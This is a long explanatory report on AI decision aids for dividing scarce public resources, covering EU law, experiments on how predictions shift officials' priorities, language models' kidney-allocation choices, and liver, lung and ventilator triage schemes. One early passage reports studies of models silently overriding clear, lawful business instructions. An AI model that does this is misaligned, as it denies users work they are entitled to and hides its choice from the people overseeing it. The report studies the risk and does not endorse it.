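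When asked for an even split, a model that follows any of these documents should report what would be lost by splitting evenly and then help. That helps an official who has made an arithmetic mistake. It does less for residents, because the rules mainly protect the choices of the person giving the instructions. If an official asks for a budget that ignores what residents think is fair, respecting the user's autonomy means helping the official override them. OpenAI's value of care includes attention to the circumstances of people affected, which could lead a model to mention the residents, but they would still have no say. Whoever sets up the model for a public agency should therefore instruct it to show the residents' preferred split as well.

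Published rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A particular danger is that a model overrides an instruction without telling anyone. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) examines this in 15 models given clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated. A public agency can run a similar test by giving the model a fixed weight for equality and checking whether its allocation matches.

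### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued in public about how much authority people should give to far more capable systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that "we really want to turn it over" in life-critical cases. Supporters argue that once AI prevents disasters better than any person can, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive less if the cars are safer.

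Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people should have agency over the future. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports Amodei's view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. But Mills had also quoted him as saying that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

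The car is a good comparison for the town where everyone faces the same hazards, because all the passengers want to arrive alive and a safer driver helps them do that. It is a poor comparison for the flood town and the fire town, which want different outcomes. Amodei's distinction is more useful, but a safety budget falls on both sides of it. Calculating the best split for a given equality weight is a task, while choosing the weight is a small act of government. An agency that buys a finished aid can delegate both the calculation and the choice of weight without noticing.

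According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says that people in the industry share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the optimistic visions leave little room for self-determination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that most company leaders reject a handover but have no better plan for superintelligence. Public budgets do not have that problem, because an aid that calculates allocations can work under existing councils, elections and courts.

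### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight. They cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, to dispatch emergency services or to triage emergency patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisations using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

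These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Software that only advises how to divide a flood budget among districts may not count as high-risk, because it doesn't assess anybody's eligibility.

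Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of their data and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, but where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still contest the result and ask for human intervention. In December 2023, in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A hospital that always followed an aid's ranking of patients could therefore face the same argument, even if a doctor signed every decision.

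In April 2025, the White House budget office gave US federal agencies a year to introduce safeguards for "high-impact" AI, including human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Its memorandum, M-25-21, doesn't bind cities or private hospitals, which make many of the decisions discussed here.

Requiring a human overseer may achieve little by itself. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Green warns that this ineffective oversight can make a faulty system look legitimate. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all before they rely on a person to catch its mistakes.

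The EU's oversight rules also do more to protect officials' authority over the software than to give residents influence over those officials. The AI Act encourages public bodies to involve affected groups when they assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights, but does not require it. An aid could satisfy Article 14 while leaving residents' wish for equality out of its objective, as long as a trained official could reject its output. The official could then choose a more even allocation, but the aid might never show them one.

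## Present the advice, knowing how it changes people's judgments

A decision aid can show an official every allocation, including the most equal one, and still change which one the official prefers. Kube, Das, Fowler and Vorobeychik (2022) found this in an experiment on services for homeless households. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues later repeated the experiment with language models in *Street-Level AI* (2025).

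The original experiment had 458 participants, recruited online. They chose which of two households should get a place in transitional housing, which lasts longer than an emergency shelter, offers more support and is scarcer. The other household would go to the shelter. Using records from St. Louis, Missouri, the researchers had built a model that predicted how likely a household was to need homeless services again within two years of receiving each kind of help. Participants saw these predictions as "low", "medium" or "high". They did three tasks:

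1. They estimated the risk for households from short descriptions. Nearly half of them first practised on examples labelled with the model's predictions.
2. They chose between households in ten pairs. Some saw only the descriptions, while others also saw the predictions.
3. They chose between more pairs, and this time everybody saw the predictions and nothing else.

The third task showed which rule people followed. Some favoured the household at greater risk if it stayed in the shelter, which puts the most vulnerable first. Others favoured the household with the lower risk after transitional housing, which puts the best predicted outcome first. Of the 179 people who were free to choose a rule, 94 went by outcome, 67 went by vulnerability, and 18 followed neither rule consistently.

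| Where people had already seen predictions | Went by outcome | Went by vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 12 | 23 |
| In the practice examples | 28 | 12 |
| In the second task | 27 | 18 |
| In both | 27 | 14 |

Among people who followed a rule, 34% of those new to the predictions prioritized the best outcome, compared with 65% of those who had seen predictions before. The researchers conclude that about a third of people would put the vulnerable first if they had never seen predictions, but the best outcome first if they had. They inferred this by comparing groups and did not observe anyone changing their mind. The group new to predictions had only 35 people, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference.

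Predictions also widened the difference between the two camps' choices. In the second task, people who saw only descriptions chose by outcome about 40% of the time, whichever rule they later followed. Among people who saw predictions, the outcome camp did so 68% of the time and the vulnerability camp 27%. People seem to have used the predictions to act on priorities they already had. But the researchers sorted participants by their answers in the third task, so part of the gap may come from people who had just switched rules because of the predictions.

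### Learning or steering

People who change their minds after seeing new figures may simply have learned something. For example, someone who had never considered whether transitional housing would work for a household might reasonably start to care about that.

Two features of the experiment count against this explanation. In the third task, everyone saw the same predictions, so people who had seen predictions earlier knew nothing more about these households. The predictions were also equally useful for either rule, because they gave each household's risk after the shelter as well as after transitional housing, and nothing in them suggested that outcomes mattered more than vulnerability. More likely, people who had spent time on predicted results came to see good results as the purpose of the task, which is closer to being steered than to learning.

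Choosing by predicted outcome doesn't always do more good, either. The household with the best predicted outcome may not be the one that gains most from the help, as with Cara in the three-patient example.

US policy directs communities to prioritize the households at greatest risk. If caseworkers reacted as these participants did, showing them the predictions would cut the share who put the vulnerable first from about 66% to 35%. The aid would override the policy without making a decision, setting a default or recommending anything. Caseworkers are trained and meet the households, so they may be harder to sway than online participants, and the researchers wanted to repeat the experiment with them.

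The precision of the display also affects how often the two rules lead to different choices. When the researchers drew pairs of real households at random, the choices differed for 1.5% of pairs if the display had three risk bands, and for 33.5% if it gave exact probabilities. With five households competing for one place, the figures were 6.0% and 63.1%. An agency that replaces bands with percentages gives its caseworkers better information, but it also leaves far more cases to each caseworker's own idea of justice.

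An agency can find out which kind of change has happened by asking officials to write down their priorities before they see any predictions, asking again afterwards, and asking anyone whose answer changed to explain why. An official who replies, "I hadn't realised that some households do well in the shelter," is describing something they learned. If an official can't give a reason, the agency should keep to the first answer, or to the public policy if there is one.

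### Why people object to software that maximises

Residents may object to an aid before they see its advice. *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* (Dietvorst and Bartels, 2022) attributes such objections to what people assume algorithms do.

In their first study, 707 people each answered questions about one of seven decisions a health insurer makes, such as whom to send advertisements or whether to cover a prescribed medicine. People thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximise, which means choosing whatever scores best on a measured outcome and ignoring everything else. The difference was 0.83 points on a five-point scale and was similar for all seven decisions.

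In the second study, 706 people rated how likely they would be to change insurer if theirs gave the decision to an algorithm. The average rating ranged from 1.81 out of 5 for advertisements to 3.38 for medicines. People were most likely to say they would switch over the decisions where they found maximising least acceptable. The correlation was −0.96 across the averages for the seven decisions, but much weaker across individuals.

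Two further studies, with 201 and 405 people, covered choices between groups, including which of two groups a helicopter should rescue from a flood. The researchers told participants that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, but the more participants saw a choice as a moral one, the more they leaned towards the human. In the larger study, this held even after controlling for how important participants thought the decision was.

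The last study separated the effect of maximising from the effect of using software. In it, 1,605 people were told that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines to cover, and some were also told that the decision-maker would be trained to maximise. The table shows how likely people were to change insurer, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
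|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

People objected to the maximising employee too, but less than to either algorithm. Training the employee to maximise closed about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary employee and the ordinary algorithm. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people may expect even a trained employee to keep respecting moral rules.

These results may not carry over fully to a public safety budget. Customers could suspect an insurer of maximising its profits, whereas a hospital that maximises survivors has a better aim. A survival floor seems to answer the objection, because it limits what the software can sacrifice for a higher total. Dietvorst and Bartels doubt that such constraints would work, since there are too many moral rules to write down and people disagree about them. But they did not test any, and their doubt is weaker for a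 budget with three districts, whose residents can say fairly quickly what they would refuse to accept.

Another answer is to let the software advise and a person decide. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked 100 people who should decide whether a child has a risky operation that could prevent paralysis. Only 4 chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone, and 64 chose the doctor advised by the computer. The researchers call this study relatively inconclusive, but it suggests that most people will accept a computer as an adviser, presumably because they expect the doctor's own judgment to settle the matter. The homelessness experiment gives a reason to doubt that it will, so public approval of an advisory role is poor evidence that the role protects anyone's values.

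### What language models choose

An official who asks a general chat model how to divide a budget may get an answer that includes a moral choice as well as a calculation. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of kidney patients that people had already judged in earlier studies. The models agreed with nearly everyone when one patient was better on every count, but when considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people had not chosen. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting.

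The models' choices also varied much less than people's. Over 14 pairs, people chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. When tossing a coin was also an option, people used it in most of the pairs and the models hardly ever did. An official who got the same answer from a model ten times might think the matter was clear, although about one person in six would have chosen differently.

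Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices made by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting those people's other choices from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When the training data included coin tosses, the models started to toss coins too, but more than 60% of their tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they did not toss in over three quarters of the cases where the person had.

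Newer models can look like the opposite of this. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked people and models who should get a kidney when two patients needed it and differed only in that one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. Among people, 67.6% gave it to the patient without that history. Models using extended reasoning did so 9.4% of the time and models without it 24.7%. Nearly all the models usually chose to decide at random.

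The models chose the random option out of concern for fairness, not indecision. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement that deciding by past behaviour would be unfair at 5.6 on average, while people rated theirs at 3.9. The models still agreed with people that the patient was responsible for the behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues reworded the random option as a coin toss and got the same result, so wording does not explain why the earlier models avoided coins. They think the models chose at random because the two patients had the same medical prospects and differed only in past behaviour, which the models would not use to decide.

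The case for drawing lots between patients with equal prospects is strong, so a model's advice can be well argued even when it departs from majority opinion. But an official who asks a model what would be fair may mistake the answer for the public's view and never learn that two thirds of people would disagree. A more capable model may not match public opinion any better, since turning on extended reasoning pushed the models, if anything, further towards random choice.

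In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible answers. When one answer represented justice, the models chose it between 57% and 70% of the time, mostly in the form that the researchers label equal distribution rather than priority for need. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for even splits, because the researchers define equal distribution in terms of whether a very expensive therapy takes too large a share of the budget. A model could choose that answer to increase the total benefit, since the money would help more patients elsewhere.

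Zhao and colleagues also found that models' answers varied with who was deciding. In OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the answer that respected a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times higher when an individual would decide than when a committee would. The dilemmas differed in other ways, so the decision-maker may not explain the whole difference. An agency can check by sending a model the same case twice and changing only who decides.

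Consistency matters most when a model has to rank many people. Pokharel and colleagues first gave eight models the household pairs from the homelessness experiment. When the models were given only predictions, each consistently followed one rule, and all but GPT-3.5 Turbo chose by outcome. Unlike people, the models didn't shift towards outcomes after making their own predictions.

The researchers then had two small models rank hundreds of real households by vulnerability, twice each. Each model's two rankings had a correlation between 0.03 and 0.48, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings' correlation with the official vulnerability scores never exceeded 0.22. Both models are old and far weaker than current ones. The researchers used them because the confidential records had to stay on their own computers, and an agency with similar records might face the same restriction. All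 four studies predate the latest models, so an agency should run similar tests on the model it plans to use.

### How strongly a chat model can persuade

A chat model that explains an allocation may also persuade people to accept it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters, even when the debaters had chosen their issues and done research beforehand, and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

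AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. The effect also extends from stated opinions to actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects when AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions.

These systems were trying to persuade, and an aid told to explain would probably have less influence. It would still have some, even if told to stick to facts, because explaining also supplies information. If it gives eight accurate points for the survival-maximising allocation and one for the even split, residents hear a one-sided case even though every statement is true. An agency can have the model make the best case for each option within the same length limit.

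The advice can also come with a statement of what the software is for. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), each participant talked with a chatbot about one of 60 British policy issues on which AI had already proved persuasive. Some first saw a card that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and quoted its instructions word for word. The disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. A card for a budget aid could read, "This software looks for the division with the most expected survivors and gives no weight to equality."

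### Four ways to show the trade-off

For the three districts, Riverside, Midtown and Hilltop, an aid could show officials and residents a table like this one.

| Option | Budget shares (Riverside / Midtown / Hilltop) | Expected survivors out of 3,000 | Survival in the least safe district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most survivors | 100 / 0 / 0 | 2,400 | 60% |
| Raise the worst off as far as possible | 57 / 43 / 0 | 2,357 | 72.9% |
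| At least a fifth of the budget each | 60 / 20 / 20 | 2,310 | 66% |
| Even split | 33 / 33 / 33 | 2,250 | 63.3% |

Each row shows a complete allocation and its total survival. In the lottery studies, people stopped favouring the less likely event once they compared complete results, whereas rewording the chances for each hazard did not help people divide a budget among hazards. Bigman and Gray found that putting figures side by side makes a large difference. When a doctor and a computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of people wanted the computer to make the decision about surgery, but 72% did when the computer's rate was 95%. Participants who rated only one of the two decision-makers were also told that doctors on average succeed 75% of the time, yet a 95% success rate did not make the computer significantly more acceptable to them.

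This format helps people notice a large difference in survival that they would otherwise miss. But a column of survival totals can steer people as the predictions did, by suggesting that only the total matters. The table therefore also needs the last column when a budget divides protection among people.

The aid can also show **a range of options**, adding how many expected survivors each one gives up for equality compared with the first row. Dickerson and colleagues fear that when a model always returns the same choice, that choice will look like the only reasonable answer. Showing several options prevents this. But whoever picks the range can influence the decision. An unsure official may settle on a middle row, and the designer can change which row that is by adding a poor option at the bottom. The agency should decide which rules the table will include before anyone sees the results.

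The phrase "cost of equality" also presents the survival-maximising allocation as the default and every other allocation as a sacrifice. The aid can describe the same step in reverse, as a move from the second row to the first that saves about 171 more people in Riverside and leads to about 129 more deaths in Midtown.

The aid could show **the best egalitarian alternative beside the even split**. Some residents may defend the even split only because it is the one egalitarian option they have seen. The second and third rows of the table both give more expected survivors than the even split and make the least safe district safer. The case for this format rests on that arithmetic, since none of these experiments tested it. The format prevents a false choice between equality and survival, but it can replace the residents' idea of equality with the designer's. The second row makes chances more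 equal but gives Hilltop nothing, whereas many people who chose the cheap screening test for everyone did so because they wanted equal treatment.

The third row, which gives every district something, is for them. Residents who also reject this option probably care about equal spending itself, and the aid should record that as their view.

When an official departs from the recommended allocation, the aid can prompt for a reason and store it with the recommended and chosen allocations. Without that record, auditors can't later tell a considered judgment from a mistake. Pokharel and colleagues cite earlier research in which caseworkers sometimes passed over more vulnerable households for others who would gain more from intensive help. Auditors who looked only at vulnerability scores would count those choices as errors.

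The format can also discourage officials from rejecting the advice. If only officials who disagree have to write an explanation, agreeing takes less work, and the recommendation begins to act as a default. The agency can instead ask for one sentence of explanation whether or not the official agrees. An official who follows the advice would then have to say, for example, why 43 more survivors justify leaving Midtown at 60%.

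## What triage and organ allocation show

Transplant services and hospitals have ranked real patients by formula for years, and patients have objected to many of the results. Their complaints are of three kinds, which are easy to confuse:

- The prediction is wrong. The formula misjudges how long somebody will live, and a comparison with what later happened to patients can show it.
- The objective is wrong. The patient would still object if every prediction were perfect.
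- Nobody was asked. The patient would object to how officials reached the decision even if the result turned out well.

Better data can correct a prediction, but it won't change an objective or give patients a say.

### Livers in the UK

Until 2018, the local transplant centre had first claim on a donated liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) now offers some livers to named patients anywhere in the country. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered. Livers could go to the patients in greatest need (Ann in the three-patient example), to those who would live longest afterwards (Cara), or to those who would gain the most (Ben). The NHS chose the third goal.

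The scheme measures it with the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency in charge, defines the score as the difference between two estimates:

score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list.

Both estimates are in days, and neither can exceed 1,826, or five years. They use 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. A working group of the agency's Liver Advisory Group developed the scheme and discussed alternatives with stakeholders. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how they built the two models from past cases, then simulated allocation by need alone, by outcome alone and by benefit.

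Younger patients scored lower than older ones, although their liver disease was equally severe. When researchers modelled the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, the median was 706 days for those aged 25 to 49 and 1,317 days for those aged 60 or over. With a transplant, both groups could expect to live for nearly 1,600 of the next 1,826 days. The gap came from expected survival without a transplant, which was 861 days for the younger group and 263 for the older.

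The five-year limit makes this worse. Suppose a 35-year-old would live 861 days without a transplant and 25 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 263 days without one and 12 years with one. The transplant would add about 22.6 years to the younger patient's life and 11.3 to the older patient's. But if the score counts only the first five years, the younger patient's gain is 965 days and the older patient's is 1,563, so the older patient gets the liver.

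Seven patient groups made this complaint in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors usually diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The groups explained that the designers had used five years because they lacked longer-term data, which changed the objective from years of life gained to years gained before a cut-off. The groups also wanted the score to count quality of life, since some people wait for years while too ill to work. They asked the agency to publish the calculation in a form that patients could follow.

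The scheme's effect on deaths is modest and hard to isolate. Before the scheme began, 10% to 11% of adults died on the list or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and no region kept the old rule for comparison. Death rates on the list did become more equal across ages, though younger patients complained that the scheme made things less equal for them in another way.

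The scheme has never relied on benefit alone. It sends about 10% of the livers that reach its main list to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whose illness the survival estimates would underrate. It picks those livers at random (491 out of 4,910 by September 2025) and allocates them by waiting time instead of the score. Doctors at each centre allocate livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, about half of the total, outside the scheme. PSC Support calls this discretion a lifeline for some of its members.

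#### Replacing benefit with need

In September 2025, a review committee circulated draft recommendations. PSC Support's *NLOS* reports that the committee proposed a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life if doctors can find a good way to measure it. The score would not use age as an unadjusted variable, and patients could appeal. That December, Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and implementation would follow. Patients may have to wait, because PSC Support says some earlier changes had gone unimplemented for more than five years after the agency's advisers agreed on them.

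Changing the objective from benefit to need would not by itself help younger patients. In the Edinburgh figures, older patients rank first under either rule because the model predicts they will die sooner without a transplant. Leaving age out of that prediction would help younger patients, since the usual measures of severity were the same in both groups.

Whether this corrects a mistake depends on whether older patients with the same test results really do die sooner. If they do, ignoring age means accepting some extra deaths on the list to treat all ages alike, and the agency should estimate how many. If unrepresentative data have exaggerated the difference, removing age may cause no extra deaths. The agency's statisticians were already examining the effect of the recommendations in November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025).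 Their results should show which is true before anyone describes the change as a sacrifice for fairness.

### Lungs in the United States

The weights in the US lung allocation score show how much it gives up for fairness. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation rules, introduced this Composite Allocation Score in 2023. Each candidate gets up to 100 points. The table lists the weights before and after a change that the OPTN's board approved in November 2025. They come from *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, published by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network.

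| Part of the score | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Priority for children and past living donors | 25 | 23.6 |
| Placement efficiency, mainly distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

Half of the original points in the lung allocation score were for survival. The 15 points for biology promote ex ante equality, because people who are short, or whose blood type or antibodies rule out many donors, would otherwise have less chance of getting a suitable lung. The UK liver score has no separate weight of this kind that people could debate.

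#### How the network chose the weights

The OPTN's lung committee used the analytic hierarchy process, asking professionals and members of the public to compare considerations two at a time and say how much more one mattered than the other. Someone who thought survival before a transplant and survival after it were equally important, and each 2.5 times as important as efficiency, would weight the three in the ratio 25 to 25 to 10.

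The committee then reviewed the results and repeated the exercise itself. At one meeting, staff showed members how each demographic group had voted and gave them a tool for testing how different weights would reorder candidates (OPTN, 2020). The tool's default weights came from the committee's own earlier answers, so the public's role in the decision was only advisory.

The committee also had information that would have helped the public. According to OPTN (2020), staff explained at another meeting that giving more weight to survival after a transplant would move older candidates down the list, because the model used age for everyone over 45. People who are asked only whether "outcomes" matter more than "urgency" might not realise that their answer affects 60-year-olds. An agency that repeats the exercise should show participants which candidates move up or down under each set of weights.

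#### The emergency change

In 2025, HRSA found that hospitals and organ agencies were increasingly placing lungs with patients outside the official order, and that the rise coincided with the new score. The board responded by adding five points to placement efficiency and cutting everything else in proportion, so distance can now outweigh a larger difference in need. Full marks for efficiency used to offset a gap equal to 40% of the range of waiting-list points, and now offset a gap of 64%.

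The lung committee had opposed the change unanimously. In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked why the board had overruled the committee, and whether the public would get to comment. They said the committee's modelling predicted more deaths on the waiting list, particularly among people who are hard to match, and that the original problem had largely resolved itself. HRSA was receiving public comments by May 2026, but parts of the change were already in force.

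Several commenters argued that the board had chosen the wrong remedy. Neeraj Sinha, who works for a member institution, proposed changing the order of offers and holding centres to account when they decline organs. If efficiency had to get the extra five points, Sinha would take them all from the 20 points reserved for children, who would still rank above almost every adult. The board instead spread the reduction over everyone, including the candidates who are hardest to match. Which group should give up points is a separate question from how much efficiency matters, and it deserved its own debate.

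The evidence on deaths is weak. A transplant physician told HRSA that the 2023 score had shortened waits and reduced deaths, but gave no figures, and the predicted harm from the 2025 change comes from a model. The effect on access is clearer. Soon after the score began, fewer people with blood type O received lungs than expected. According to Sinha, this was because the simulations had underestimated the effect of ending priority for recipients with the donor's exact blood type. The network gave type O candidates more points that September, and the 2025 change removed some of them.

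That prediction was wrong, and the network could correct it by watching the results. The complaint that nobody was asked would still apply even if the 2025 change caused no additional deaths, because the board bypassed the committee and the public exercise that had given the weights their procedural legitimacy.

### Hearts, and patients who never reach the list

Some unfair rules don't rely on predictions. In the UK, children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times as long. After pressure from families and doctors, NHS Blood and Transplant announced on 2 December 2026 that children would get much higher priority from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). More accurate survival estimates could not have shortened the children's wait, because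 the rule itself put them behind adults.

Doctors can also respond to a rule in ways that weaken it. In 2018, the US transplant network gave more priority to heart patients at high risk of dying, including those on short-term mechanical support. Hospitals then used this support more often, though the increase varied widely between them, and survival after transplants did not improve. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* concludes that the change may have achieved neither efficiency nor equity. A designer who simulates a new score on past patients will miss such changes in behavior, because those patients' doctors were following the old rule.

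All these scores rank only people already on a waiting list. According to the same review, Black patients in the US are less likely to be referred for assessment. An agency could therefore equalise chances for everyone on the list and still leave people with the same disease with very different chances overall.

### Ranking patients for ventilators

When COVID-19 threatened to exhaust the supply of ventilators in 2020, many US states and hospitals planned to rank patients by their chance of survival, so as to save the most lives. Officials, doctors and ethicists wrote most of the rules in a hurry. Many of these rules used the SOFA score, which gives up to four points for the failure of each of six organ systems. Patients with fewer points would come first.

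A statistic called the AUC measures how well such a score distinguishes patients who die from those who survive. It is the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen patient who died as being at greater risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In a 2021 research letter in *JAMA*, Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 people with COVID-19 pneumonia who needed ventilators. SOFA had an AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone.

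These figures determine how many more people would die under a fair draw. Suppose a hospital has 100 ventilators for 100 pairs of patients, and in each pair one person would survive with a ventilator and the other would die even with one.

| How the hospital chooses within each pair | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 |
| SOFA score (AUC 0.59) | 59 |
| Age alone (AUC 0.66) | 66 |
| An imaginary score with an AUC of 0.87 | 87 |

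Giving everyone an equal chance leads to 9 more deaths than choosing patients by SOFA, and 37 more than choosing them by the much better score. An official who would accept up to 20 more deaths to hold the draws should hold them when the alternative is SOFA, but not when it is the better score. The official's values are the same in both cases, and only the quality of the prediction differs. With real pairs of patients, the draws would lead to fewer additional deaths on average, because in many pairs both patients would live or both would die.

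SOFA also overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) found this in *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, which tested the score on 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure in 27 hospitals. In a simulation of a widely used rationing policy, the errors wrongly kept 9.4% of Black patients out of the highest-priority group. One cause was creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and leaving it out of the score reduced the bias.

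Even an official who cares only about saving the most lives should want to fix this bias as much as anyone, because it would send ventilators to people less likely to be saved by them. Correcting it would make the policy both fairer and safer. The harm also depends on how the hospital sets priorities. Overestimating a patient's risk of death lowers their priority for a ventilator if the likeliest survivors come first, but raises it if the sickest do. A supplier who tests a model for bias therefore has to know which rule the hospital will use.

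### Lotteries and reserved shares

Hospitals in Pittsburgh used lotteries for scarce drugs. The New York Times' *Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?* reports that Robert Truog, a doctor and ethicist, had become interested in lotteries for ventilators, but there turned out to be enough machines. Remdesivir, an antiviral drug, did run short. Douglas White, a critical care doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, thought a lottery would be much better than a points system, and his group designed one with Truog.

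The University of Pittsburgh (2020) published a model policy for allocating a scarce drug, which aims to maximise survival where there is evidence to guide the choice and otherwise uses chance. Patients qualify only if they resemble those in trials that showed the drug to be safe and effective. If good evidence emerges that one group benefits more, that group gets priority. If there still isn't enough for everyone who qualifies, the hospital uses a weighted lottery or a reserve system, which sets aside part of the supply for particular groups. A reserve guarantees a group its share of the doses, whereas a lottery only makes that share likely.

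For remdesivir, a committee of ethicists and clinicians set the weights listed by Rethinking Clinical Trials. If an ordinary patient had a 40% chance of getting the drug, the weights would work roughly as follows:

| Patient | Adjustment | Chance of getting the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No special factor | None | 40% |
| Essential worker | Up by a quarter | 50% |
| Lives in one of the most deprived areas | Up by a quarter | 50% |
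| More likely than not to die within a year from another illness | Down by half | 20% |

The committee later also raised the chances of pregnant patients. The lottery gave even someone close to death some chance, which a ranking would have denied them. Patients who lost the draw could not enter again the next day, because supplies were so limited. The lottery ran from May to July 2020 and led to a more equitable distribution, according to RT Magazine.

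*Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* examined the 33 states that published their methods. Some supplied hospitals on request or in order of application, so patients' chances of getting the drug could depend on how quickly somebody asked. Others allocated it according to the number of COVID-19 patients. Pittsburgh's lottery also let researchers learn which patients benefited most, because it allocated the drug at random. That knowledge can justify giving some groups priority later, so a lottery held while predictions are poor may help save more people once predictions improve.

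#### Winning the draw and getting the drug

*Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes a later lottery in the same hospital system, for 450 doses of Evusheld received in December 2021. Evusheld was an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. Clinical experts and community representatives took two weeks to design the lottery. They rejected first come, first served and referral by doctors because both would leave some people with no real chance and probably widen existing inequalities.

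The system limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immunity. It entered people from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods twice, partly because they were more likely to catch the virus. Without the second entry, everyone would have had a 4.2% chance of winning a dose. With it, 7.3% of people from those neighbourhoods won one, compared with 3.5% of the others. The others' chance fell by less than one percentage point because the favoured group was small.

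Pennsylvania did not allow race to be considered directly, but the neighbourhood weights affected Black and white patients differently because 45% of eligible Black patients lived in the disadvantaged areas, compared with 14% of white patients.

| | Share of eligible patients | Share of lottery winners | Share of those who received the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 16.6% | 29.1% | 28.8% |
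| Black patients | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |

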